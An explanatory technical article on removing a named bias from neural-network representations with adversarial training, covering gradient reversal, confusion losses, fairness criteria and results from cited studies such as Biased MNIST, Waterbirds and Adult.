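# Adversarial removal of a known bias from learned representations, and why the bias must be named first

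## How a model comes to rely on a bias, and what removing it would mean

Adversarial removal of a known bias trains a neural network so that its internal summary of an input carries as little information as possible about one chosen variable, such as a person's gender or the background colour of a photograph. A second network is trained to predict that variable from the summary, while the first is trained to make the prediction fail, often by flipping the sign of a training signal (gradient reversal). The method needs a record of the chosen variable for the training examples, so it cannot remove biases that nobody has named or biases that nobody can sort into classes, such as the texture of an image.

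A typical image classifier has two parts. The encoder takes in the pixels and computes the representation, Z, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers (a vector). The classifier head, often a single layer, turns Z into a probability for each possible answer. Both parts consist of adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a developer supplies training examples with their right answers (the task labels, Y) and a loss function, which scores how badly the predicted probabilities fit those answers. For each batch of examples, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure does not specify which properties of the image the encoder should use, so the encoder can come to rely on any property that lowers the loss.

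### Frogs and swamps

Many photographs of frogs show swamps, so a model that recognises swamps will be right about most of the frog pictures in such a collection. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to define two terms. The signal is the set of cues essential for recognising the object, here the frog's shape and skin pattern. The bias variable, written B, is a cue that goes with the task label in the data but is not essential to it, here the swamp. The paper distinguishes the two with an imagined intervention, in which the frog is moved from the swamp to a desert. It is still a frog, so the correct label does not change.

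The test depends on someone's judgement of what the right answer would be after the change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this "a problem-specific judgement" that each analyst must make. For example, whether a film's genre is a reasonable cue for a review's sentiment depends on what the prediction is for.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make that judgement. Of the 287 papers they read, only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more objected that the correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that it was harmful (80) or that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave several of these reasons. The choice of reason hardly matters when all four apply, as they do to a pneumonia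 detector that picked up the metal token technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. The token's position differs between hospitals. Other cases are less clear. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet picture of an angler holding up a tench, where the angler counts as irrelevant only because the possible labels include "tench" and not "angler". Waterbirds, a standard benchmark that shows water birds and land birds against water or land, is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird. A birdwatcher might well disagree, since habitat is evidence about species.

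In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found the word "bias" used for two different problems: predictions that depend on an attribute, and accuracy that differs between groups. Either problem can occur without the other. On artificial data, they built a classifier that ignored the attribute and gave positive answers at the same rate in both groups, but was 100% accurate for one group and 65% for the other. A different classifier used the attribute and gave positive answers for 36% of one group and 65% of the other, but was 86% accurate for both.

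Adversarial removal targets a model's dependence on an attribute. The attribute may be a misleading correlate, like the swamp, or a protected attribute such as sex or race, which should not enter the decision even where it would help predict the outcome. Neither kind of bias is related to a network's "bias term", the constant that a layer adds to its weighted sum, or to "inductive bias", the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others.

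### Why training picks up the swamp

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For a single example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so the loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training minimises the average loss over all examples.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone has looked at the input:

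H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

For a fair binary variable, with equal numbers of frogs and birds, this is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, or 0.693 nats with natural logarithms. It is also the lowest average cross-entropy a model can reach if it ignores the picture, since the best it can do is predict "50% frog" every time.

Now suppose that 95% of the frogs sit in swamps and 95% of the birds fly against the sky. A model that detects only the background, and answers with 95% confidence, has an average cross-entropy of about 0.29 bits. That figure is the conditional entropy H(Y|B), the uncertainty about the animal that remains once the background is known. The difference is the mutual information between label and background:

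I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the animal reduces uncertainty about the background by the same amount as the reverse. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent. In this example, detecting only the swamp removes 71% of the loss before the encoder has extracted any information about frogs.

Using an animal's shape would remove more of the training error, but shape is harder to extract from pixels than a patch of green water. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that although the bias variable appears nowhere in the training objective, the model will prioritize it if it correlates strongly with the label and is the easier feature to learn. The paper also describes a "simplicity bias" in deep networks, which favour simple patterns such as backgrounds even where a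 more intricate pattern predicts equally well. The model then fails on the bias-conflicting examples, the frogs against the sky and the birds in swamps, which are too few to affect the average error much.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not show it

Developers normally test a model on examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data. The held-back frogs also sit in swamps, so a model that detects swamps rather than frogs still passes the test.

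Bahng and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Biased accuracy comes from a test set with the same link between bias and label as the training set. Unbiased accuracy comes from a test set in which the bias variable is unrelated to the label. To control the link exactly they made Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which an image receives with a set probability, and otherwise the image gets one of the other colours. An ordinary network gave these results:

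| Share of training images with the digit's own colour | Biased accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100% | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% |
| 99.0% | 100% | 89.1% |

Guessing would score 10%. The network in the top row had learned almost nothing about digits and the one in the bottom row had learned a lot, yet both got a perfect score on the conventional test. A few counterexamples can also make a large difference, at least on a problem this easy. Increasing them from one in a thousand to one in a hundred raised the score from chance to 89%.

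The same problem occurs outside toy datasets such as coloured digits, even in encoders with far broader training. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used encoders trained on images paired with text. They froze each encoder, trained a new linear head on Waterbirds, and measured accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. When 95% of the training birds had the matching background, the head on CLIP scored 79.8% on average and 61.6% on its worst combination. At 100%, the figures fell to 62.4% and 24.5%. SigLIP 2 did slightly better at 95% and about the same at 100%. Random guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 24.5% means that the head was classifying those images by background more often than by bird. When the correlation is perfect, "water bird" and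 "water" fit the training labels equally well, so the labels give the head no reason to use the bird instead of the background.

Larger systems that caption images and answer questions about them have a similar weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes part of their errors to objects that usually appear with certain backgrounds. It also criticizes existing evaluations for mostly reporting aggregate scores, which do not separate answers based on the object from those based on the scene.

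To measure unbiased accuracy, somebody must already suspect the background in order to build a test set in which background and label are unrelated. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) argues that methods for correcting models have the same limitation, since they typically assume that someone has already identified the misleading attribute and so leave the problem of discovering it unsolved.

### What "removed" can mean

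Deleting the column that records an attribute from a table of data about people does not stop a classifier from relying on that attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain why in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Many other columns correlate weakly with the deleted one. Visits to Pinterest, for instance, had a slight correlation with being female in the United States, and enough such correlations together predict gender well. A classifier that used the attribute will learn to use this redundant encoding instead and compute much the same function as before. Because of this, and because data such as photographs have no column to delete, researchers try to change the learned representation, with three different aims that people often confuse.

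- Z ⊥ B: the representation is independent of the bias. The mutual information I(Z;B) is zero, and nobody who has only Z can tell swamp from sky better than chance.
- Z ⊥ B | Y: the representation is independent of the bias given the task label. Among frogs alone Z reveals nothing about the background, and likewise among birds.
- Ŷ ⊥ B: the final prediction, written Ŷ, is independent of the bias. The model answers "frog" equally often for swamp pictures and sky pictures, whatever Z may contain.

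In the frog data, a Z that identifies the animal perfectly also carries at least 0.71 bits about the background, because frogs are usually pictured in swamps. A model that is always right on such data therefore cannot satisfy Z ⊥ B or Ŷ ⊥ B. It can satisfy independence given the label, which allows Z to carry only the information about the background that follows from knowing the animal. On a test set that shows frogs and birds equally often in both settings, perfect accuracy no longer conflicts with the first two conditions, and an encoder that responds only to shape can satisfy all three.

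Whether Z ⊥ B holds depends on both the data and the encoder. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for demographic groups in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If only the share of positive cases in each group changes, independence given the label still holds, but unconditional independence generally does not.

If the head works from Z alone, each aim guarantees a standard fairness criterion. Z ⊥ B guarantees demographic parity (Ŷ ⊥ B), meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Z ⊥ B | Y guarantees equalized odds, meaning equal rates of true and false positives across groups. The converses do not hold, because a head can give zero weight to the part of Z that encodes the background, and its predictions may then be independent of B while Z is not. That may be enough for a single classifier, but it offers little to someone who plans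 to reuse the encoder with a new head, as Zaazou and Thomas did with CLIP, because the new head can learn to use the background again.

In experiments, the aims conflict much as the algebra predicts. Parikh and colleagues modified Dutch, a tabular benchmark, to widen the difference in positive cases between the groups. On this version, an ordinary model had a gap of 0.30 between the groups' rates of positive predictions and a gap of 0.05 in their error rates. Training for Z ⊥ B cut the prediction gap to 0.01 but raised the error gap to 0.31. Training for Z ⊥ B | Y cut the error gap to 0.03 but lowered the prediction gap only to 0.27.

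The original test requires that changing the bias not change the answer. Veitch and colleagues show that the condition that best matches this test depends on how the data arose. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the text of a film review, a predictor that passes the test must be independent of the bias given the label. If the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review earns it "helpful" votes, and a common cause such as product type links the bias and the label, the predictor must be independent of the bias without conditioning on the label. Enforcing the wrong condition may discard more information than necessary.

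Even the right condition is only a proxy for the test, because the condition concerns statistics over a population and the test concerns individual inputs. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) states that a predictor that passes the test satisfies conditional independence, but that satisfying it implies nothing about how close a predictor comes to passing.

Exact independence is also hard to confirm from a finite sample. *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (2021) proposes measuring the remaining dependence as the mutual information between the representation and the protected attribute. *FairNVT* (2026) describes the more common practice of testing how accurately a classifier can infer the attribute from the representation.

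### What a person has to supply

Methods for removing a bias differ most in what someone must know beforehand. In the review by Li and colleagues, 246 papers on dependence assume a known attribute with labels. In this approach, a person names the bias, records its value for the training examples, and trains the model against it. Only eight papers address a bias that is known but has no labels. For that case, Bahng and colleagues build a model that embodies the bias, a network so restricted in design that it can learn little else, and train the main model to differ from it. Another 30 papers treat the bias as unknown and try to infer it from how training goes, mainly by finding the examples that break the prevailing pattern and giving them more weight.

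## Training against a named variable with gradient reversal

Developers who train against a bias label usually start from a requirement already written by someone else. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, color and religion, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) gives a legal requirement of this kind as the first example for its method. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) adds moral goals and the need for evidence in legal proceedings.

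Having to name the variable is a strength because it replaces a goal that is hard to test, such as "the model should be fair", with one that a developer can train for and an auditor can check, such as "nobody should be able to tell an applicant's gender from the representation". Edwards and Storkey also measure discrimination in the decisions themselves, as the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, so a classifier that approves 30% of women and 40% of men scores 0.10. They prefer to remove the variable from the representation because one party can then be responsible for fairness while another builds any classifier on top.

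A legal list does not specify which kind of independence to aim for, and the standard can change while the list stays the same. A US rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed "disparate impact" from the regulation that implements the credit act. Lenders are still prohibited from discriminating by race, but the consumer finance regulator will no longer use statistical analyses of unintended bias to identify discriminatory lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts might not accept the regulator's interpretation.

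The labels can also be a legal problem, because a record of each person's ethnicity or religion is sensitive data. In the European Union, a new Article 4a of the AI Act allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The permission now covers all AI systems and models, not just high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

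### From redundant units to protected attributes

The mechanism predates its use against bias. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in a 1991 technical report as "predictability minimization", a way to make the parts of a representation independent of one another. In the journal version, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992), each unit of the representation has its own predictor, which learns to guess that unit's value from all the other units. Training, which requires no labels, adjusts the predictors to reduce their error and the units to increase it, so each unit comes to carry information that the others lack. Schmidhuber's 2019 review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, classes this as a minimax game, in which one network minimises the function that the other maximises.

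Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier that would work on two collections of images when only one had task labels. They trained a second network to predict a label supplied with the data, the domain label, which records the collection an image came from, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. A network trained only on plain handwritten digits scored 57.5% on digits blended into colour photographs. Training the encoder against the domain label raised the score to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on the blended digits with their task labels. The method failed on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

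Edwards and Storkey applied the method to groups of people instead of collections of images, using gender and race as the labels. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) then generalized it in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* to an attribute with any number of values that may or may not be related to the task.

Gradient reversal is still in regular use. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the foundational adversarial strategy in work on speech. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) attaches a demographic adversary to RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, through gradient reversal.

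### One training step

Adversarial training adds an adversary to the encoder and the task head. The adversary is a classifier that predicts the bias variable from the representation, so each training example needs a bias label as well as a task label.

1. The encoder computes the representation, here written h. The head predicts the task label from h, and the adversary turns the same h into probabilities for the bias classes.
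2. The program computes two cross-entropy losses, L_task for the head and L_adv for the adversary.
3. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works back from each loss towards the input. The head's weights move to lower L_task and the adversary's weights move to lower L_adv, so both classifiers get better at their own job.
4. On its way from the adversary to the encoder, the gradient of L_adv passes through the gradient reversal layer. In the forward direction this layer does nothing: h goes in and h comes out. In the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

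With μ as the learning rate, or step size, the three updates are:

encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_f)

head: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_y

adversary: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_d

The minus sign before λ is the only difference from ordinary training. No function returns its input unchanged and also has a slope of −λ, so Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". A developer can add the layer to almost any network without changing the rest of the training code.

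To illustrate the effect of the sign, suppose the representation is a single number, h = 0.5, and the true bias class is 1. The adversary assigns bias class 1 a probability of σ(2h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

- The adversary outputs σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and its loss is −ln 0.731 ≈ 0.313.
- The gradient of this loss with respect to h is 2 × (0.731 − 1) ≈ −0.538. It is negative, so a higher h would make the adversary's task easier.
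- Ordinary gradient descent with a step of 0.1 would raise h to about 0.554, and the adversary's loss would fall to 0.285.
- With reversal and λ = 1 the gradient becomes +0.538. The same step lowers h to about 0.446, and the adversary's loss rises to 0.343.

(In a real network, the step changes the encoder's weights, which changes h.) An example from bias class 0 that starts at h = −0.5 moves the opposite way, to −0.446. The distance between the two examples shrinks from 1 to 0.892. Over many steps, the representations of the two classes move closer together until the adversary can no longer separate them.

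The task loss also acts on h. Suppose the head predicts σ(h) and the correct label is 1. The task gradient is then 0.622 − 1 ≈ −0.378, which pushes h up while the reversed gradient pushes it down. At λ = 1 the two sum to +0.160, and h falls to 0.484. At λ = 0.5 they sum to −0.109, and h rises to 0.511. Whether the encoder gives up a feature that serves both classifiers therefore depends on λ, which someone has to choose.

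Ganin and Lempitsky increase λ during training because the signal from an untrained adversary is noisy. They set λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

Implementations also differ in where they put λ. In the 2014 paper it sits inside the reversal layer, so it doesn't scale the adversary's own updates. The longer follow-up, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), multiplies the adversary's whole loss by λ and uses the layer only to flip the sign. The encoder gets the same gradient either way, but in the second version a small λ slows the adversary under plain gradient descent.

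The adversary must be trained to predict the bias, and only the encoder should be trained to make it fail. Raff and Sylvester explain why it fails to work if we remove the special layer and penalise the whole network, adversary included, for predicting the bias correctly. The network could keep all the information about the bias in h and invert the answer in the adversary's last layers, a strategy they describe as throwing the game. The penalty would vanish, but the head could still use everything in h. In the example above, the adversary's weight would drift from 2 to −2 and h could stay the same.

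### Taking turns, and whether training settles

The older way to train with the same opposing objectives is to alternate updates. Edwards and Storkey hold the encoder fixed on one batch and change the adversary's weights to lower its prediction loss. On the next batch they hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder and head to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss. (The pseudocode in their paper swaps the symbols for the two sets of weights.) The turns can also be uneven. In one version of his experiments, Schmidhuber trained the predictors for five passes over the data before each turn of training the units.

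Alternation gives a developer more control over the balance between encoder and adversary. Edwards and Storkey note that the encoder receives only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if it is too poor. In the one-number example, the adversary's confidence at h = 3 is 99.8% and the gradient is only −0.005, about a hundredth of the gradient at h = 0.5, so the encoder is pushed least where the bias is most visible. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above, for example, 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Xie and colleagues instead chose the reversal layer, citing earlier work that found it easier to optimise because encoder and adversary change in step.

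Neither procedure is guaranteed to converge. Reversal turns training into a game between networks, and such a game can cycle without converging. Acuna, Law and colleagues prove in *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) that gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a local equilibrium only if the learning rate stays below a certain bound. Their result shows that Ganin and Lempitsky claimed too much when they wrote that gradient descent with their layer converges to a saddle point, meaning a set of weights at which the adversary cannot lower its loss and the encoder and head cannot improve the combined objective.

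The small example shows how circling happens when the adversary's weight also learns, with the same step size, and the task head is left out. In the first step the weight rises from 2 to 2.013 while h falls to 0.446. Later h falls below zero, so the two bias classes have swapped sides. The adversary's weight then shrinks and turns negative, and h climbs again. The weight and h circle the point where both are zero, moving slightly further out with each step.

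Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which compute several trial gradients before each step. Accuracy rose by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. Their experiments concern domain labels, but they use the same reversal layer. The result is a reason to be cautious about any single training run, because an adversary near chance at the last step may be there only temporarily as training cycles.

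### The encoder's objective against a perfect adversary

Suppose, though, that training works as well as it possibly could. Xie and colleagues worked out what the encoder would then be minimising. They write S for the bias variable and h for the representation. Their encoder E and head M minimise, and their adversary D maximises, the quantity

J = E[γ log q_D(s|h) − log q_M(y|h)]

Here q_D(s|h) is the probability the adversary assigns to the true bias class, q_M(y|h) is the probability the head assigns to the right answer, E[·] is the average over the data, and γ weights the adversarial term, much as λ does above.

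When the encoder is fixed, maximising the average of log q_D is the same as minimising the adversary's cross-entropy. For any given h, that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true distribution p(s|h) plus a penalty that is zero when q_D equals p(s|h) and positive otherwise. The best adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities of the bias classes given h, and by the same reasoning the best head outputs p(y|h).

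Substituting these back into J leaves a problem for the encoder alone. The average of log p(s|h) is minus the conditional entropy H(S|h), and the average of −log p(y|h) is H(Y|h), so the encoder minimises

H(Y|h) − γ H(S|h)

Given the representation, the objective makes the task label as certain as possible and the bias variable as uncertain as possible. Since H(S|h) = H(S) − I(S;h), and H(S) depends only on the data, this is equivalent to minimising H(Y|h) + γ I(S;h). An adversary that sees only h therefore pushes towards unconditional independence, Z ⊥ B, rather than independence given the task label.

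The derivation assumes networks of unlimited capacity and enough training time. A real adversary's loss is never below H(S|h) on average and is usually above it. The encoder can therefore improve its objective by encoding the bias in a form that this particular adversary cannot decode, so leakage should be tested separately after training.

The minimum depends on how the bias and the task are related. Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a "win-win" equilibrium, the bias and the task are independent. For example, the lighting in a photograph is unrelated to whose face it shows, so an encoder can discard the lighting and keep everything about identity. Both terms reach their best values together, and γ does not affect the solution.

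In a "competing" equilibrium, the bias variable helps to predict the answer, as age or gender may in credit data. The two terms then cannot both reach their best values, and γ sets the trade-off between them. The frogs and birds from the previous section are an example, because their backgrounds match the animal 95% of the time. A representation that encodes only the animal scores 0 − 0.29γ on the objective, and one that encodes nothing scores 1 − γ. Once γ exceeds about 1.4, the empty representation has the lower, and therefore better, score.

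### Why the adversary cannot be the only loss

An encoder that outputs the same vector h for every input defeats any adversary, because the adversary can then do no better than output the frequency of each bias class. Edwards and Storkey call this the trivial solution. Adversarial removal therefore always needs a second loss that rewards the encoder for keeping some information in h.

(Schmidhuber's preferred version of predictability minimisation did not have this particular problem, because there the predictors guess the units themselves. A constant unit is perfectly predictable and so gets the worst possible score. Gender is not under the encoder's control, so a constant representation leaves it as unpredictable as it can be.)

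The second loss can be the task loss if the developer knows what the representation is for. Otherwise it can be a reconstruction loss, the squared error when a decoder rebuilds the input from h. Edwards and Storkey allow both, each with its own weight. They demonstrate reconstruction on 10,168 photographs of faces, where half of the training images have text printed over them. The label says only whether an image contains text, and the training set never includes the same photograph with and without it. The adversary's loss removes the text, while the reconstruction loss preserves the face. The results look plausible at normal size but not when enlarged.

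A second loss with too little weight may not prevent collapse. Raff and Sylvester weight their adversary's loss at 100 times the task loss. On Adult, a census dataset where the task is to predict an income above $50,000, they report 75.4% accuracy, discrimination of 0.0000 and consistency of 1.0000. Consistency measures how closely each person's prediction matches those of the most similar people. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer gets exactly these two fairness scores. On a dataset of hospital stays, one version of their method gets the same two scores with 84.9% accuracy, and Xie and colleagues mention that 85% of that dataset shares one label. Raff and Sylvester choose the final model by lowest discrimination and use accuracy only to break ties, which would favour such a classifier. Some of these networks probably gave nearly everyone the same answer.

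If the representation is informative and the adversary is at its limit, there is a guarantee about decisions. It uses the H-divergence, a measure of how well any classifier from a chosen family H could tell two groups apart. Each classifier in H answers "yes" at some rate in each group, and the H-divergence is twice the largest difference between the two rates that any of them achieves. Edwards and Storkey prove that the discrimination of a task classifier from H is at most half the H-divergence between the two groups' representations, because the task classifier's own difference cannot exceed the largest in the family.

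For example, suppose the best classifier in the family misidentifies the group 40% of the time, with equal numbers in each group. By Ganin and colleagues' formula, the divergence is about 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.4. No task head from that family can then have approval rates that differ by more than 20 percentage points between the groups, including heads that nobody has trained yet. This makes it attractive to have one party clean the data and another use it. But the guarantee depends on the best classifier in the family, and the adversary at the end of training may be much worse. The guarantee also does not cover heads from a richer family than the adversary's.

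### What the early experiments reported

Xie and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that use no adversary, Learned Fair Representations and the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Both penalise a measured distance between the groups' representations.

| Dataset | Prediction | Bias variable | Xie and colleagues | Variational Fair Autoencoder | Learned Fair Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
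| German credit | good credit rating | gender | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Adult | over $50,000 | age | 0.844 | 0.813 | 0.823 |

The German dataset has only 1,000 people, compared with 45,222 in Adult, so a lead of 0.017 is weak evidence. On both datasets, the adversarial method kept more accuracy than the other ways of removing the same variable. Compared with using the original data, overall accuracy was similar or lower, but accuracy rose on people who break the usual pattern, meaning those from the group that is rarer among people with the same answer. For them, it rose from 0.748 to 0.788 on Adult and from 0.648 to 0.676 on German credit. One would hope to see this increase if the network had relied on the bias before.

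To check for remaining information about the bias variable, they trained a logistic regression to predict it from the finished representation. On the fairness datasets, its accuracy was close to that of always guessing the larger group. But logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, while the adversary in these experiments was a three-layer network. The encoder had already learned to defeat that adversary, so an attacker, meaning a classifier trained after the encoder is finished, should be at least as capable.

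The results on face photographs are more revealing. The Extended Yale B dataset shows 38 people under five lighting conditions, and the task is to recognise the person. This is the win-win case, and accuracy on identity rose from 0.78 with the original images to 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. Accuracy on the lighting condition fell from 0.96 to 0.57. The paper presents this as evidence that the method can filter out the lighting, but guessing among five equally common conditions would give an accuracy of only 0.20. The task benefited even though the representation still held plenty of information about lighting.

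Their encoder takes the bias variable as an extra input, on the reasoning that a network can brighten a picture if the picture is labeled as dark. The design can therefore be used only where the bias label is available at prediction time as well as in training. In Ganin and Lempitsky's version of the reversal layer, the trained classifier needs only the input itself.

Edwards and Storkey compared their version with Learned Fair Representations on the Adult dataset, where gender was the bias variable, and on US hospital records, where race was. They combined accuracy and discrimination into one score and varied the weight on discrimination. The adversarial method did significantly better over most of the range of weights. Increasing the adversary's weight relative to the task lowered discrimination at first, then made little difference.

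### A current use, and the variables left out

Deleting explicit gender cues from a CV can leave other gender information for an adversary to remove. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic CVs whose suitability scores had a built-in gender bias. They encoded the short biographies with nine pretrained language models. A classifier could identify the applicant's gender from the original CVs with at least 96.9% accuracy. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%.

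They then trained networks to predict the biased scores, with and without gradient reversal. To measure unfairness, they took the 100 applicants with the best unbiased scores and calculated the difference between the shares of men and women in that group whom the network also ranked in its top 100. On the original biographies, reversal narrowed this gap for all nine language models. With RoBERTa, it fell from 0.545 to 0.212. Scrubbing the text without an adversary brought RoBERTa's gap down to 0.129, but adding reversal to the scrubbing raised it to 0.250. Across the nine models, reversal on scrubbed text narrowed the gap for five and widened it for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements scrubbing and does not replace it, but in their results, whether it improves on scrubbing alone depends on the language model. The data are synthetic, and real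 CVs contain messier clues to gender, so the two methods could compare differently in practice.

Naming one variable also leaves the others unprotected, and can make them worse. Raff and Sylvester tested this on the hospital records, which contain both race and gender:

| Attributes given to the adversary | Discrimination by race | Discrimination by gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.046 |
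| Race only | 0.002 | 0.071 |
| Gender only | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Both | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Their explanation is that a network deprived of one informative feature recovers the lost information from others, including other protected ones. In a second version of the method, however, which trains the representation to reconstruct the input, protecting race alone slightly lowered discrimination by gender, from 0.028 to 0.020, although protecting gender alone more than doubled discrimination by race. Protecting both attributes worked in both versions, but only because the dataset recorded both and someone had thought to include them.

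## Confusion losses and the bias written as a fixed label

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, which has no upper limit. The encoder can therefore keep raising the loss past its value for random guessing, making the adversary confidently wrong. Suppose there are two bias classes and the adversary gives the true class a probability of 0.01 on every example. Its loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61, compared with 0.693 if it gave each class a probability of 0.5, so the encoder does very well on the adversarial part of its objective. But the representation still separates the two classes perfectly, since flipping the adversary's answers gives the correct bias class every time.

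A fully trained adversary would not stay in that position, since more training would flip its answers. Xie and colleagues' derivation still holds because it assumes a perfect adversary. The problem arises earlier in training, when the encoder and adversary can cycle as they did in the one-number example from the previous section.

With three or more classes, reversal can also miss information in the probabilities the adversary assigns to the wrong classes. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compare the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for an example whose true class is the first. Reversal scores them equally because the adversary's loss depends only on the probability of the true class. But the first output is more informative, since it makes the third class about three times as likely as the second.

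### A uniform target

The confusion loss gives the encoder a different target. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, proposed it for the problem that Ganin and Lempitsky had worked on, a classifier that must handle two collections of images. The loss is the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability:

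L_conf = −Σ (1/K) log q_k

Here K is the number of bias classes and q_k is the probability the adversary gives to class k. With two classes, the two losses compare as follows:

| Probability given to the true class | Adversary's own loss, which reversal raises | Confusion loss, which the encoder lowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
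| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The confusion loss is lowest at 0.5 and rises equally on both sides, so it penalizes the encoder as much when the adversary is reliably wrong as when it is reliably right. In Roy and Boddeti's example, the loss is 1.19 for the uneven output and 1.10 for the uniform one.

The confusion loss also changes the size of the encoder's gradient, and sometimes its direction. Suppose the earlier adversary, which gives bias class 1 a probability of σ(2h), sees an example from that class. At h = 3, where the reversed gradient was only 0.005, the gradient of the confusion loss is 2 × (0.998 − 0.5) ≈ 0.995, about 200 times as large. If h has overshot zero and reached −0.5, gradient reversal with a step size of 0.1 moves it further from zero, to −0.646, while the confusion loss moves it back to −0.454.

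*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) also identifies the vanishing gradient as a drawback of gradient reversal. A common remedy is to train the encoder on inverted labels, which gives stronger gradients. But if the representations of both groups are changing, the adversary can flip the sign of its prediction, and training oscillates. The paper presents the confusion loss as the solution to this oscillation.

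With a uniform target, the encoder gains nothing by revealing the bias, even when the bias classes are unequal in size. Suppose 80% of the faces in a dataset are men. If the representation contains no information about gender, the adversary should predict "man" with probability 0.8, which gives a confusion loss of 0.916 rather than the 0.693 for equal classes. If the representation instead let a perfect adversary predict 0.7 for half the faces and 0.9 for the other half, the average loss would rise to 0.992. The loss is a convex function of the probability, so any variation around the average increases it. Leaving the task loss aside, reversal and the confusion loss therefore have the same ideal solution against a perfect adversary, a representation independent of the bias, but they differ in how training reaches it.

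The uniform target contains no bias label. The adversary needs labels to learn from, but the encoder's own step does not. Roy and Boddeti point this out for a close relative of the confusion loss, in which the encoder maximises the entropy of the adversary's output. The encoder can then also learn from images without bias labels, or from data where privacy rules keep the sensitive label away from it. (The entropy version does not share the strong gradient. At h = 3 in the example above, its gradient is about 0.03.)

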